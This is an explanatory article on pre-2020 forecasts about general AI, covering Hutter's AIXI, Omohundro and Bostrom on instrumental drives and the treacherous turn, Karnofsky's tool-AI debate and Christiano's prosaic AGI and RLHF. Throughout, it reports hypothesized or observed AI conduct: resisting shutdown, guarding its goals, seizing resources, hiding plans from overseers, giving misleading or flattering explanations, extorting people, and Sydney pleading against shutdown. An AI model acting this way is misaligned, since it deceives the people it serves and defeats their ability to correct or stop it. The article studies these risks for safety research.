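# Forecasts made before 2020 that general AI would come from scaling existing methods, or would not be an agent

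## What general AI was expected to look like before 2020

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks. Before 2020, most people who wrote about its risks pictured a single machine that pursued its own goals and was probably built on ideas nobody had yet found. Of the few who expected something else, some thought that existing machine-learning methods might be enough if engineers made the systems much larger, and others thought that a very capable system need not pursue goals. The debate included Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI" (2011–2012), Paul Christiano's "prosaic AGI" (2016), Gwern Branwen's reply that tools would become agents (2016), the expectation that scale would be enough (2017–2019), Rohin Shah's argument that intelligence does not require goals (2018–2019), Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services"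 (2019) and Steven Byrnes's writing on general AI from prediction alone (2019). Companies have since built general language models, and then agents out of those models, so readers can now compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Basic terms

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as playing chess. A general system can do many unrelated tasks, such as playing chess, translating a letter and finding a mistake in a tax return, without anyone rebuilding it for each. Breadth comes in degrees. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) still counted every existing AI as narrow, but they saw a trend toward generality in AlphaZero, a program that had reached the top level at several board games. A system can do many tasks and still be mediocre at most of them, but their definition of AGI requires human-level performance as well as breadth.

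An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. A program asked to arrange a week in Lisbon is an agent if it searches for flights, compares hotels, pays, and rebooks when the airline cancels. A program that translates the hotel's confirmation is not an agent, because it turns an input into an output and stops. Mathematical writing often uses the word more loosely. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls any system an agent if it interacts with an environment in cycles, outputting an action and receiving a perception. The translation program also fits this definition, so an advanced AI could be an agent in the looser sense whether or not it pursues outcomes.

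A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a robot can play either chess or checkers, and its utility function gives 1 for a win at chess, 0.3 for a win at checkers and 0 for anything else. If it has a 40 percent chance of winning at chess and a 90 percent chance at checkers, the expected utility is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for chess and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for checkers, so a robot that maximizes expected utility plays chess.

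In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, so the training procedure must determine which of forty moves contributed to the result.

Self-supervised learning hides part of the data and trains a model to predict it from the rest, so it needs no rewards or human labels. For example, it might hide the last word of "the kettle has boiled, so I will make the tea" and correct the model if it predicts "bed". A language model is trained to predict text, and usually gets further training to make it useful. Given the first lines of a letter of complaint, it can write the rest.

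### The unified-agent picture

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the most exact version of the majority view. He argued in 2003 that most if not all known facets of intelligence can be described as maximizing some utility function, so it is enough to study goal-driven AI. The result was AIXI, a mathematical model of a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as an agent that receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward from its environment after each action. Before acting, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Simple explanations therefore dominate, since a program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. AIXI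 then considers its possible future actions and the perceptions that might follow, averages the total reward over the weighted programs, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

Nobody can run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. Hutter offered it as a definition of the problem that practical systems could approximate, and a scaled-down version did learn tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and Pacman from reward alone, without being given the rules. AIXI contributed the idea of general AI as a single learner that works in every environment and uses all its abilities to gain future reward. Prediction is one component of this. Hutter describes a path from induction to prediction to decision to action, and a language model that has only learned to predict lacks the last two steps. He also ran a contest for compressing text from Wikipedia, because he reasoned that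 compressing well is close to predicting well and ultimately to acting intelligently.

Hutter also imagined a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI and living freely in society. He thought it would probably improve itself, since that would raise its reward, and that it might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. But he called the subject essentially unexplored, and did not settle whether such a robot could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in.

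Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in California, had already given firmer answers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have a set of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a short talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he applied the argument to his example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well.

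The robot has reason to rewrite its own software, because a better algorithm would improve every future game. A careless rewrite could also change its goal, so it has reason to work out exactly what that goal is and store it as an explicit utility function. Omohundro supported this with a theorem from economics, which says that an agent is open to exploitation if it does not behave as if it maximized expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep traveling in a circle, wasting time and energy. A self-improving system would look for such flaws in itself and remove them when the repair did not take too many resources. It would protect its utility function, because a robot with some other goal would neglect chess. It would resist shutdown, because it cannot play chess while switched off. And it would gather space, time, energy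 and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal, and its goal of playing chess does not include avoiding harm to whoever had them before.

Omohundro later restated the point about shutdown in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding it, while very smart people continued to dispute it.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no purpose except to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, because these help with almost any final goal. Bostrom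 named self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a small final goal might not limit its activity. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could finish them and, if it had no better use for resources, keep acquiring more in order to recount the paperclips, because each recount would make it very slightly more certain that it had succeeded.

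In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these ideas to a wide audience, Bostrom added the "treacherous turn". In his example, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, its best method is to be helpful, charming and profitable, and it passes every test. Once it is capable enough, a surer method is to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If it can foresee that people would object, it hides the plan until they can no longer stop it, so good behavior in testing is poor evidence about behavior later. Bostrom also considered oracles, AIs that only answer questions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, he allowed that an oracle could be a tool with no agency or an agent that can act only by answering.

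### From capable to goal-directed to resource-seeking

The step from having goals to seeking resources is the better supported part of this argument. It is hard to see how extra resources would fail to help a powerful system with a far-reaching goal and little opposition. Bostrom himself noted that an agent may do better to leave resources alone if it cannot easily acquire or use them, or if it has rivals of similar power. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who was trying to build AGI, objected in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, that a "wide range" of goals might mean 90 percent of them or 0.01 percent, and that nobody knew enough to say which (Goertzel, 2015). He added that the machines people build will not be a random draw from all possible minds, since people will design and teach them. These objections weaken any claim about how likely the danger is, but they do less against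 the claim that a machine which does maximize a far-reaching goal would be dangerous.

Much less argument supports the step from being capable to having goals. In his talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. Everitt and colleagues used a definition by Shane Legg and Hutter that likewise treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals, across a wide range of environments. Both definitions require an intelligent system to have goals, so they don't show whether engineers could build something enormously capable without them. The theorem about exploitation doesn't show this either, because it applies to agents that already have preferences. Even those agents may be under little pressure to become coherent. Bostrom observed that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some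 incoherent beliefs.

Critics came to think that the field had taken this step without noticing. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a pervasive, often unstated assumption that any superintelligent agent must be maximizing some utility function over the long term. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described earlier studies in much the same way. Both were arguing for alternatives, so they had a motive to overstate how dominant the assumption was. But the survey by Everitt and colleagues, including Hutter, supports their description. It treats orthogonality, convergent goals and AIXI as the core of what researchers understood about AGI, and names reinforcement learning as the most promising framework for building it. It covers dissenting views and the replies to them in two paragraphs under the heading "Alternate Views".

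These texts said little about how anyone would build the agent. Omohundro's argument did not depend on whether it came from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, and Everitt and colleagues wrote that one could only guess at the technology. A reader could accept everything in Bostrom without having a view on whether the methods of 2014 were nearly sufficient or hopeless.

### Three questions that come apart

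The forecasts are easier to compare when each has to answer the same questions:

- Method: would existing methods suffice if scaled, that is, given more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rather than new ideas?
- Unity: would the result be one general system or many narrow ones?
- Agency: would it pursue outcomes of its own accord?

In the unified-agent picture, a system acts "of its own accord" in the sense that it has standing goals and pursues them whether or not anyone has asked. A travel program that spends an hour rebooking flights is an agent while it does so, but the traveler chose the outcome and the program stops once the flights are booked. Many possible systems are like this program, falling between the unified agent and a system that never pursues an outcome.

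Whether existing methods would be enough, whether general AI would be a single system, and whether it would pursue outcomes are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. For example, a laboratory might make a text-predicting network from 2019 ten thousand times larger, change nothing else, and get a system that drafts contracts, explains proofs and translates Portuguese, but does nothing until someone types a request. This would be a single general system built with existing methods, and it would not pursue outcomes. If the laboratory then trained the same network by reinforcement learning, with a company's profit over ten years as the reward, until it hired, invested and lobbied without instructions, it would pursue an outcome while still being a single system built with existing methods.

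A third possible world has ten thousand separate programs instead of such a network. Each does one task, such as reading X-rays, designing bridges or writing further programs. Scaling existing methods was not enough to produce them, and all of them depend on a learning principle discovered in 2040. No single program is general, and none takes account of anything beyond its own task.

Shah denied that intelligence logically requires goals, but thought it quite likely that superintelligent systems would be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. A writer could therefore be right that superintelligence without goals is possible but wrong to expect that people will choose to build it.

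### Forecasts, conditionals and recommendations

Writers on advanced AI also make different kinds of statements, often within a page of each other. "One company will sell a general AI by 2030" is a forecast. "If a company builds an AI that maximizes profit, the AI will resist shutdown" is a conditional claim. "Do not build AI with long-term goals" is a recommendation.

The forecast is wrong if the product has not appeared by the end of 2030. The conditional can be proved wrong only if somebody builds the profit-maximizer. If nobody does, it remains untested, even if many other AI systems turn out to be docile. Historians can establish whether developers followed the recommendation and what resulted, but it may have been good advice even if everyone ignored it.

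Omohundro made a forecast, a conditional claim and a recommendation within ten minutes. His claim that AIs "will want to acquire basic resources" is worded as a forecast, but his reasoning supports a conditional claim about systems that pursue goals and whose designers have not counteracted the tendency. The talk ends by recommending great care in design. The dissenters also mixed predictions with recommendations. Shah expected goal-directed systems by default but urged researchers to look for alternatives, so reading his advice as a prediction would reverse his view. Drexler acknowledged the mixture in a section heading of his report, which states that the AI-services model has "both descriptive and prescriptive aspects".

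## Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI" (2011–2012)

Holden Karnofsky was helping to run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, when he began to question the idea that general AI would be a unified agent. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky thought the institute had assumed that general AI would be an agent, even though nearly all the software he knew of worked out an answer and showed it to somebody.

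Karnofsky argued this at length with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a transcript of their phone call of May 10, 2011, together with six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. He found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he doubted they would apply to what actually happened.

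A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the charity. One of his three main objections was based on the distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. He posted the essay on May 11, 2012, on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote.

### Google Maps as a model for general AI

Karnofsky's standard example was Google Maps. The program compares possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the screen. The program is far better than Karnofsky at planning routes, but it is not trying to maximize anything by what it displays, so it has no reason to trick him. He used the word "tool" for AI that works out options and displays them, leaving people to act. He thought almost any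 software could run this way. IBM's Watson had spoken its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its top candidates with scores.

Karnofsky's tool differs from an oracle in that it would have no goal. In the institute's writings, as he read them, an AI that only answers questions was still an agent, either a hostile one locked in a box or one whose goal was to give helpful answers. He also complained that Omohundro's definition of AI assumed that an AI has goals.

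In the essay, Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". One reason was that software had kept becoming more capable in new domains while people continued to use it as a tool. The other was an intuition, which he did not hold with great confidence, that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. On this view, if programmers can find the boundary between scoring and acting, they can build a system that scores actions without carrying them out.

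He also claimed that a tool, if built, would still be dangerous but much safer than an agent, and he criticized the institute for encouraging people to build agents.

### One request, step by step

In an email of May 18, 2011, Karnofsky wrote his idea out as pseudocode, a rough program meant for people to read. It has four steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Take each possible action and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
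3. Score the outcome with the utility function, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. Report the best action to the user.

Suppose a hospital manager asks how to shorten waits in the emergency department for no more than $500,000. Step 1 might produce a function that takes off one point for every minute of average waiting, and gives −1,000 to any plan that goes over budget. The program then tries four plans:

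| Plan | Cost | Predicted average wait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a doctor at night | $420,000 | 95 minutes | −95 |
| Do blood tests on arrival | $60,000 | 110 minutes | −110 |
| Send ambulances elsewhere every second night | $0 | 70 minutes | −70 |
| Build a new wing | $30 million | 40 minutes | −1,000 |

The program first picks the night doctor as the best plan so far, rejects the blood tests, and then finds that the ambulance plan scores higher than the night doctor. Karnofsky wanted the program's report to break the winning plan into parts and show its predicted consequences, so the manager learns that some patients would travel 25 minutes longer and a few would die on the way. She had forgotten to rule that out, so she adds the condition and runs the program again, and this time it picks the night doctor.

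If a programmer changes "report" in step 4 to "execute", the program sends the order to the ambulance dispatcher instead of showing it to the manager. The utility function, predictions and scores stay the same, but the program is now an agent, and patients die because nobody typed in a condition the program needed.

Karnofsky took this to show that a programmer has to add agency to a system. Without it, he argued, a person can catch a badly stated wish before it does harm. People could even use a tool to study what an agent with a given utility function would do before they built the agent. He thought they would not build it until they were very confident it was safe, just as no reasonable person was tempted to let Google Maps drive the car.

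Tallinn drew the opposite lesson from the same change, because anyone could make it. He imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. When he asked whether such a loop would be easy to add, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky also agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, since it would help its owner get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about somebody connecting it to a bad goal, and he did not think research on safe goals would help with a greedy owner.

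They also disagreed about step 2. Karnofsky regarded prediction as a calculation on fixed data, which need not act on the world any more than a person does when thinking through a plan. Tallinn called the prediction function a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. He argued that a system that can predict the effects of any action has to be extremely capable, and asked what would stop it from taking over more computers when faced with a very hard question.

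By the end of June, Tallinn had reduced Karnofsky's position to three claims: the first general AI would be a tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. He thought Karnofsky was at least 99 percent sure that all three were true. Tallinn himself put the probability at less than 10 percent, partly because there were so many "ANDs". Three independent claims that are each 90 percent likely have only a 73 percent chance of all being true. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought their remaining disagreement was mostly about philosophy and intuitions about how people would use AI, and little of it was about computer science.

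### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied later in 2012. He accepted that a tool might be the right thing to build but denied that it was the obvious choice, and he thought building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He argued that "just make suggestions" sounds simple in English, but a programmer would still have to supply four parts that Karnofsky had named without explaining: the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world, the planner and the explanation.

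The hospital manager's request shows why the first part is hard. She wanted shorter waits without extra deaths, and without many other things she would never think to list. Karnofsky answered that she would see the deaths in the report and correct the request, so his answer depends heavily on the other three parts.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed a tool version of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only what it will sense next. The programs that generate its predictions might represent the world as atoms or as something no person would recognize, and nobody could point to the part of this world model that stands for a patient. Karnofsky countered that Google Maps doesn't work the way people think either, but its developers had still built a display that people can read. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was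 too simple to be a guide. He pointed to the winning entry in a contest to predict Netflix customers' film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and whose individual predictions were already much harder to explain.

The planner in Karnofsky's pseudocode goes through every possible action. This works for four plans, but a plan with ten decisions and a hundred options for each has 10^20 versions, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every route. A real planner has to take shortcuts, so its recommendations depend on which plans its search finds easily as well as on the utility function. He also doubted Karnofsky's idea that general AI would run the human prediction method on better hardware. Researchers needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to establish that any position of a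 Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, and nobody finds such solutions with innate planning ability alone. A machine that outdid these researchers would have to do original research and write new programs.

His objection to the explanation was the most damaging, because Karnofsky's case for safety depends on people checking the plan. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. Programmers could require explanations that people understand, but the machine would then need a standard for choosing among many possible explanations. If it judges them by how good the outcome will be, it may give a false account that leads the user to do what it scores highly. If it judges them by how happy the user is, it may resort to flattery. Karnofsky could answer that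 his program scores actions, not reports. That answer works for a route map, where one picture covers everything that matters, but it is much weaker for a plan with ten thousand consequences, because something has to decide which twenty the user will read about.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's account of past software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust the fuel mix without anyone's approval, and factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act without it. People notice the software they interact with and overlook the rest. These examples undercut Karnofsky's inference from past software to future AI, because people had often stopped approving each action once doing so was more trouble than it was worth. They do not show that most software is agentic, since a fuel controller that follows a fixed rule is neither a tool nor an agent in Karnofsky's sense.

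### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2016, Karnofsky had lost much of his confidence in the distinction. He had assumed that AI experts ignored the institute because they had a good argument against it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that the difference between tools and agents had been a strong candidate for that argument. But after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no AI researcher use the distinction against the book.

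He gave technical reasons in a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written while he was leading Open Philanthropy. He thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) also seemed to make it extremely hard to see why a system produced a given output. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

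### How the forecast turned out

Karnofsky's forecast about agency looked good for the first years of general language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a hospital manager could ask it about waiting times, read the answer, argue with it and decide for herself. The unified-agent picture gave no reason to expect a period when machines could discuss law, medicine and programming but did nothing between questions.

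Unlike the program in Karnofsky's email, these chatbots predict their answers piece by piece and need not list plans or score them. If a chatbot recommends the night doctor, it may contain no score of −95 and no rejected ambulance plan for the manager to inspect. If she asks for its reasons, it predicts more text, which may not describe how it reached the recommendation. Karnofsky had expected safety to come partly from being able to see the machine's reasoning clearly, which chatbots did not allow.

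He had also expected people to understand intelligence before they built it. In 2011 he thought that a general AI could not learn by trial and error without a perfect simulation of the whole world, and that its makers would probably have to work out how humans make predictions and program that method. Developers instead trained large networks to predict text that people had written, without knowing what method the networks would learn. This training also supplied much of the first part missing from Karnofsky's design, because a system trained on so much human writing can usually infer what a request leaves out.

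His prediction about narrow systems was less accurate. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that people working with specialized AIs would make the institute's research obsolete before general AI arrived, and gave the example of a "philosopher AI" that could only do philosophy. The chatbots developed later could discuss philosophy, but could also write software and plan a holiday.

### The 2023 exchange and its five-year test

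On April 8, 2023, about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ben West asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right. His post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West 2023), presented Karnofsky's forecast alongside Yudkowsky's reply and Gwern Branwen's later argument that agents would outcompete tools.

JP Addison answered that "both were fairly wrong". Single systems had become useful for many more things than the tool camp would have predicted, but they were also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him because he had expected so much general ability to require agency. He softened his verdict after rereading the essay. Karnofsky had argued fairly narrowly that AI need not be an agent, and in that he seemed to have predicted the world of 2023, though Addison still expected agents to come.

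Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, thought "extremely non-agentic" was an overstatement, because language models predict what people write, and people are agents. He recalled that Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, had tried to talk many users out of shutting it down. This counts against Karnofsky's claim that there is no reason to expect manipulation from a system without goals, because a model can write a manipulative plea by continuing a conversation as a manipulative person would. Another commenter, RobertM, considered the distinction confused. He argued that if a machine makes better plans than people do for changing the world, it hardly matters whether anyone has given it the means to act, and that people on the internet had already shown how quickly they would provide those means.

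One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* was more sympathetic to Karnofsky. The commenter recalled an old illustration of AI risk in which an enchanted broom, told to fill a cauldron, floods the room to be as certain as possible that the cauldron is full. ChatGPT handled such requests with common sense. The commenter thought this should make people less sure of the older picture, though it did not settle worries about deception or the pursuit of power.

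Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed. He thought AI was heading by default toward "pretty much exactly" the agents that MIRI had feared. He would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without people in the loop, and could not learn online (from experience while in use). He made an exception if this happened because people had coordinated to slow things down.

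The five years end in April 2028, but the result is already clear. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures them by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave GPT-4's figure as four minutes. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best models could now finish tasks of about a working week, about 600 times GPT-4's figure.

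There are good reasons not to read this as a week of ordinary office work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from data published by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on such benchmarks. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kokotajlo's test was about long series of actions without human involvement, and a model that takes even a few hours' worth of steps on its own does far more than autocomplete. He would have been wrong only if all his conditions held, so it makes no difference whether current systems count as learning online.

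Kokotajlo's test was weaker than the claim it was meant to check. MIRI had feared an agent with standing goals of its own, but a model can pass the test by spending the equivalent of a week on a program somebody asked for, even if it then stops.

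## Paul Christiano's "prosaic AGI" (2016)

In an essay dated November 19, 2016, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who would soon join OpenAI, questioned whether building general AI would require a new idea. He called general AI "prosaic" if it can replicate human behavior but its makers have learned nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They would take an existing learning method, give it far more computing power, adjust it many times, and find that it works.

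### The claim and its conditions

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent. He saw no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required people to understand how thinking works.

Christiano wrote that if prosaic AGI is possible, there is a significant chance that people will build broadly human-level AI in the next 10 to 20 years, which means by some point between late 2026 and late 2036. He did not put a number on "significant". Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that prosaic AGI was possible, and a 40 percent chance that it would arrive by 2036 if so, could agree with the whole essay and still give it only an 8 percent chance of arriving by then.

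Christiano needed only a modest probability of prosaic AGI because he was arguing about what safety researchers should work on. Many people thought it was too early to study alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people want, because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. He answered that if prosaic AGI is plausible, researchers may already know what it will look like. In 2016 they could write a reinforcement learning program that might become superhuman with enough computing power, but not one that would make the resulting system pursue human values. He saw no reason to think that building the system would teach them how to do that.

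He admitted that many details were unknown, such as the design of the network, but he argued that not knowing them reduces the value of early research only by a limited factor. Suppose a safe method works for only one network design, and the most likely design has a 25 percent chance of being the one that developers use. Researchers who work on that design now have a one in four chance of doing useful work, so waiting until the design is known would make them at most four times as productive. In general, waiting multiplies productivity by at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. Against this, he guessed that an hour of alignment research is perhaps ten times as valuable if advanced AI arrives within 15 years, which is also the case in which prosaic AGI is most likely. If alignment turned out to be easy, researchers could find a solution quickly and move on. And if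 AGI needed a new idea, it would probably still use many existing techniques.

### A company that maximizes profit

Christiano thought developers would most likely train superhuman prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, because taking other methods beyond human performance would require new ideas. A system that learns by copying people has no better-than-human examples to learn from, while a reinforcement learner needs only a score and can keep improving after it plays better than any human. The essay does not predict a general system that only responds to questions.

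He illustrated the danger with a company run entirely by software, which he called a decentralized autonomous organization. Its reward is its profit. With powerful enough reinforcement learning, it makes cheaper goods than its human competitors, and it also gets better at influencing governments and at manipulating or extorting whoever is in its way. The shareholders do well as long as they control its computers and its reward, and the public may benefit too while the company is weak enough for the law to restrain it. Eventually such companies become more powerful than their owners and the police. Nobody knows how to make them serve the shareholders' actual interests at that point, because a program can easily calculate profit but not what the shareholders want.

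People could agree to use only restricted systems. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone else. For this reason, Christiano compared the situation to nuclear weapons. He thought humanity would probably cope, with a significant risk that it would not. He later told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that the possibility of failing at alignment made the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation.

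The example shows less clearly what goals the company's software would have. Training a system on profit selects for behavior that earned profit during training, but the system might behave that way without having profit as its goal. When a reader raised this in a comment on a later copy of the essay, Christiano accepted it and replied that there is a huge gap between knowing that rewards have unpredictable effects and having a method that carries out people's wishes.

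### Approval-directed agents

Christiano had been looking for an alternative to goal-driven AI since 2014. In an essay that December, he described an agent, Arthur, that works for a person named Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the move that Hugh would think best, while a goal-directed program would play the move most likely to win, even if its owner would think it a blunder.

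The result depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur is driving toward a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. If he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.995 to a detour that wastes twenty minutes, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has about 0.995, so Arthur takes it.

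Unlike Karnofsky's tool, Arthur is an agent, since it takes many actions without waiting for Hugh. But it has no outcome of its own to protect. Hugh only has to judge the next action, whereas the designer of a goal-directed agent has to specify a goal that stays good however far the agent pursues it. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work and Hugh notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to hide it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

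Arthur is limited by Hugh's judgment, because it never takes an action whose merits Hugh cannot see. It might also pursue goals internally, for example by running calculations to predict Hugh's ratings better. Christiano answered that Arthur could use Hugh's approval to choose its calculations too. A powerful search through possible actions may also find one whose description misleads Hugh into rating it highly. Christiano therefore thought the overseer should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions, but no person can stay smarter than an AI that keeps improving.

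### Iterated amplification

Christiano's proposed solution was to improve the overseer along with the AI. A person who wants to build an excellent personal assistant would proceed like this:

1. She trains a model to imitate how she does the job herself.
2. She takes on harder work with many copies of the model to help her. One copy finds a time for the client's weekly meeting, another checks the client's budget, and she combines their answers.
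3. She trains a new model to produce directly what she and the copies produced together.
4. She replaces the old copies with copies of the new model and repeats the process.

Step 2 is the amplification, because the person and her helpers can do more than she could alone. Step 3 compresses their slow teamwork into a single fast model. OpenAI compared the method to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero used a network to guide a long search for good moves, trained the network to predict the search's results, and then searched again with the better network. The rules of Go determine who has won, but no rule determines what makes a good personal assistant, so the standard comes only from the person's decisions about how to divide the work and what to do with the answers.

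Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the method on five mathematical puzzles. In one, the model sees a rule for rearranging 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 64 rearrangements. A question about 64 rearrangements can be split into finding where the item is after 32, then finding where 32 more would take it. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model that had seen the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

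The puzzles were a favorable case because a short program split the questions. The experiment therefore did not test the assumption most in doubt, that people can split up real problems such as economic policy.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a more realistic task. They cut novels into passages and trained a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to summarize each passage, then to summarize groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge a summary of summaries without reading the novel, whereas judging book summaries directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. But this meant that no reader had the whole book in view, and while the finished summaries usually contained important events, they often left out other important details or missed the broader context. About 5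 percent matched the quality of human summaries.

### From backflips to chatbots

A simpler idea had far more influence on practice. Seven months after the essay on prosaic AGI, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced a reward written by the programmer with a learned one. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot moving, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The robot then trains by reinforcement learning on the predicted reward, while the person keeps comparing new clips.

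The reward model gives each clip a score. If the scores are a and b, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Scores of 3 and 2, for example, give a probability of 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's choices.

With about 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results. The people giving feedback saw less than 1 percent of what the system did, and for an Atari game their time would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. However, they had to keep giving feedback during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected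 all the comparisons at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it returned the ball endlessly.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this technique, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. People chose the best of four continuations of a text. When the model was trained on 5,000 such choices about style, people preferred its writing to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

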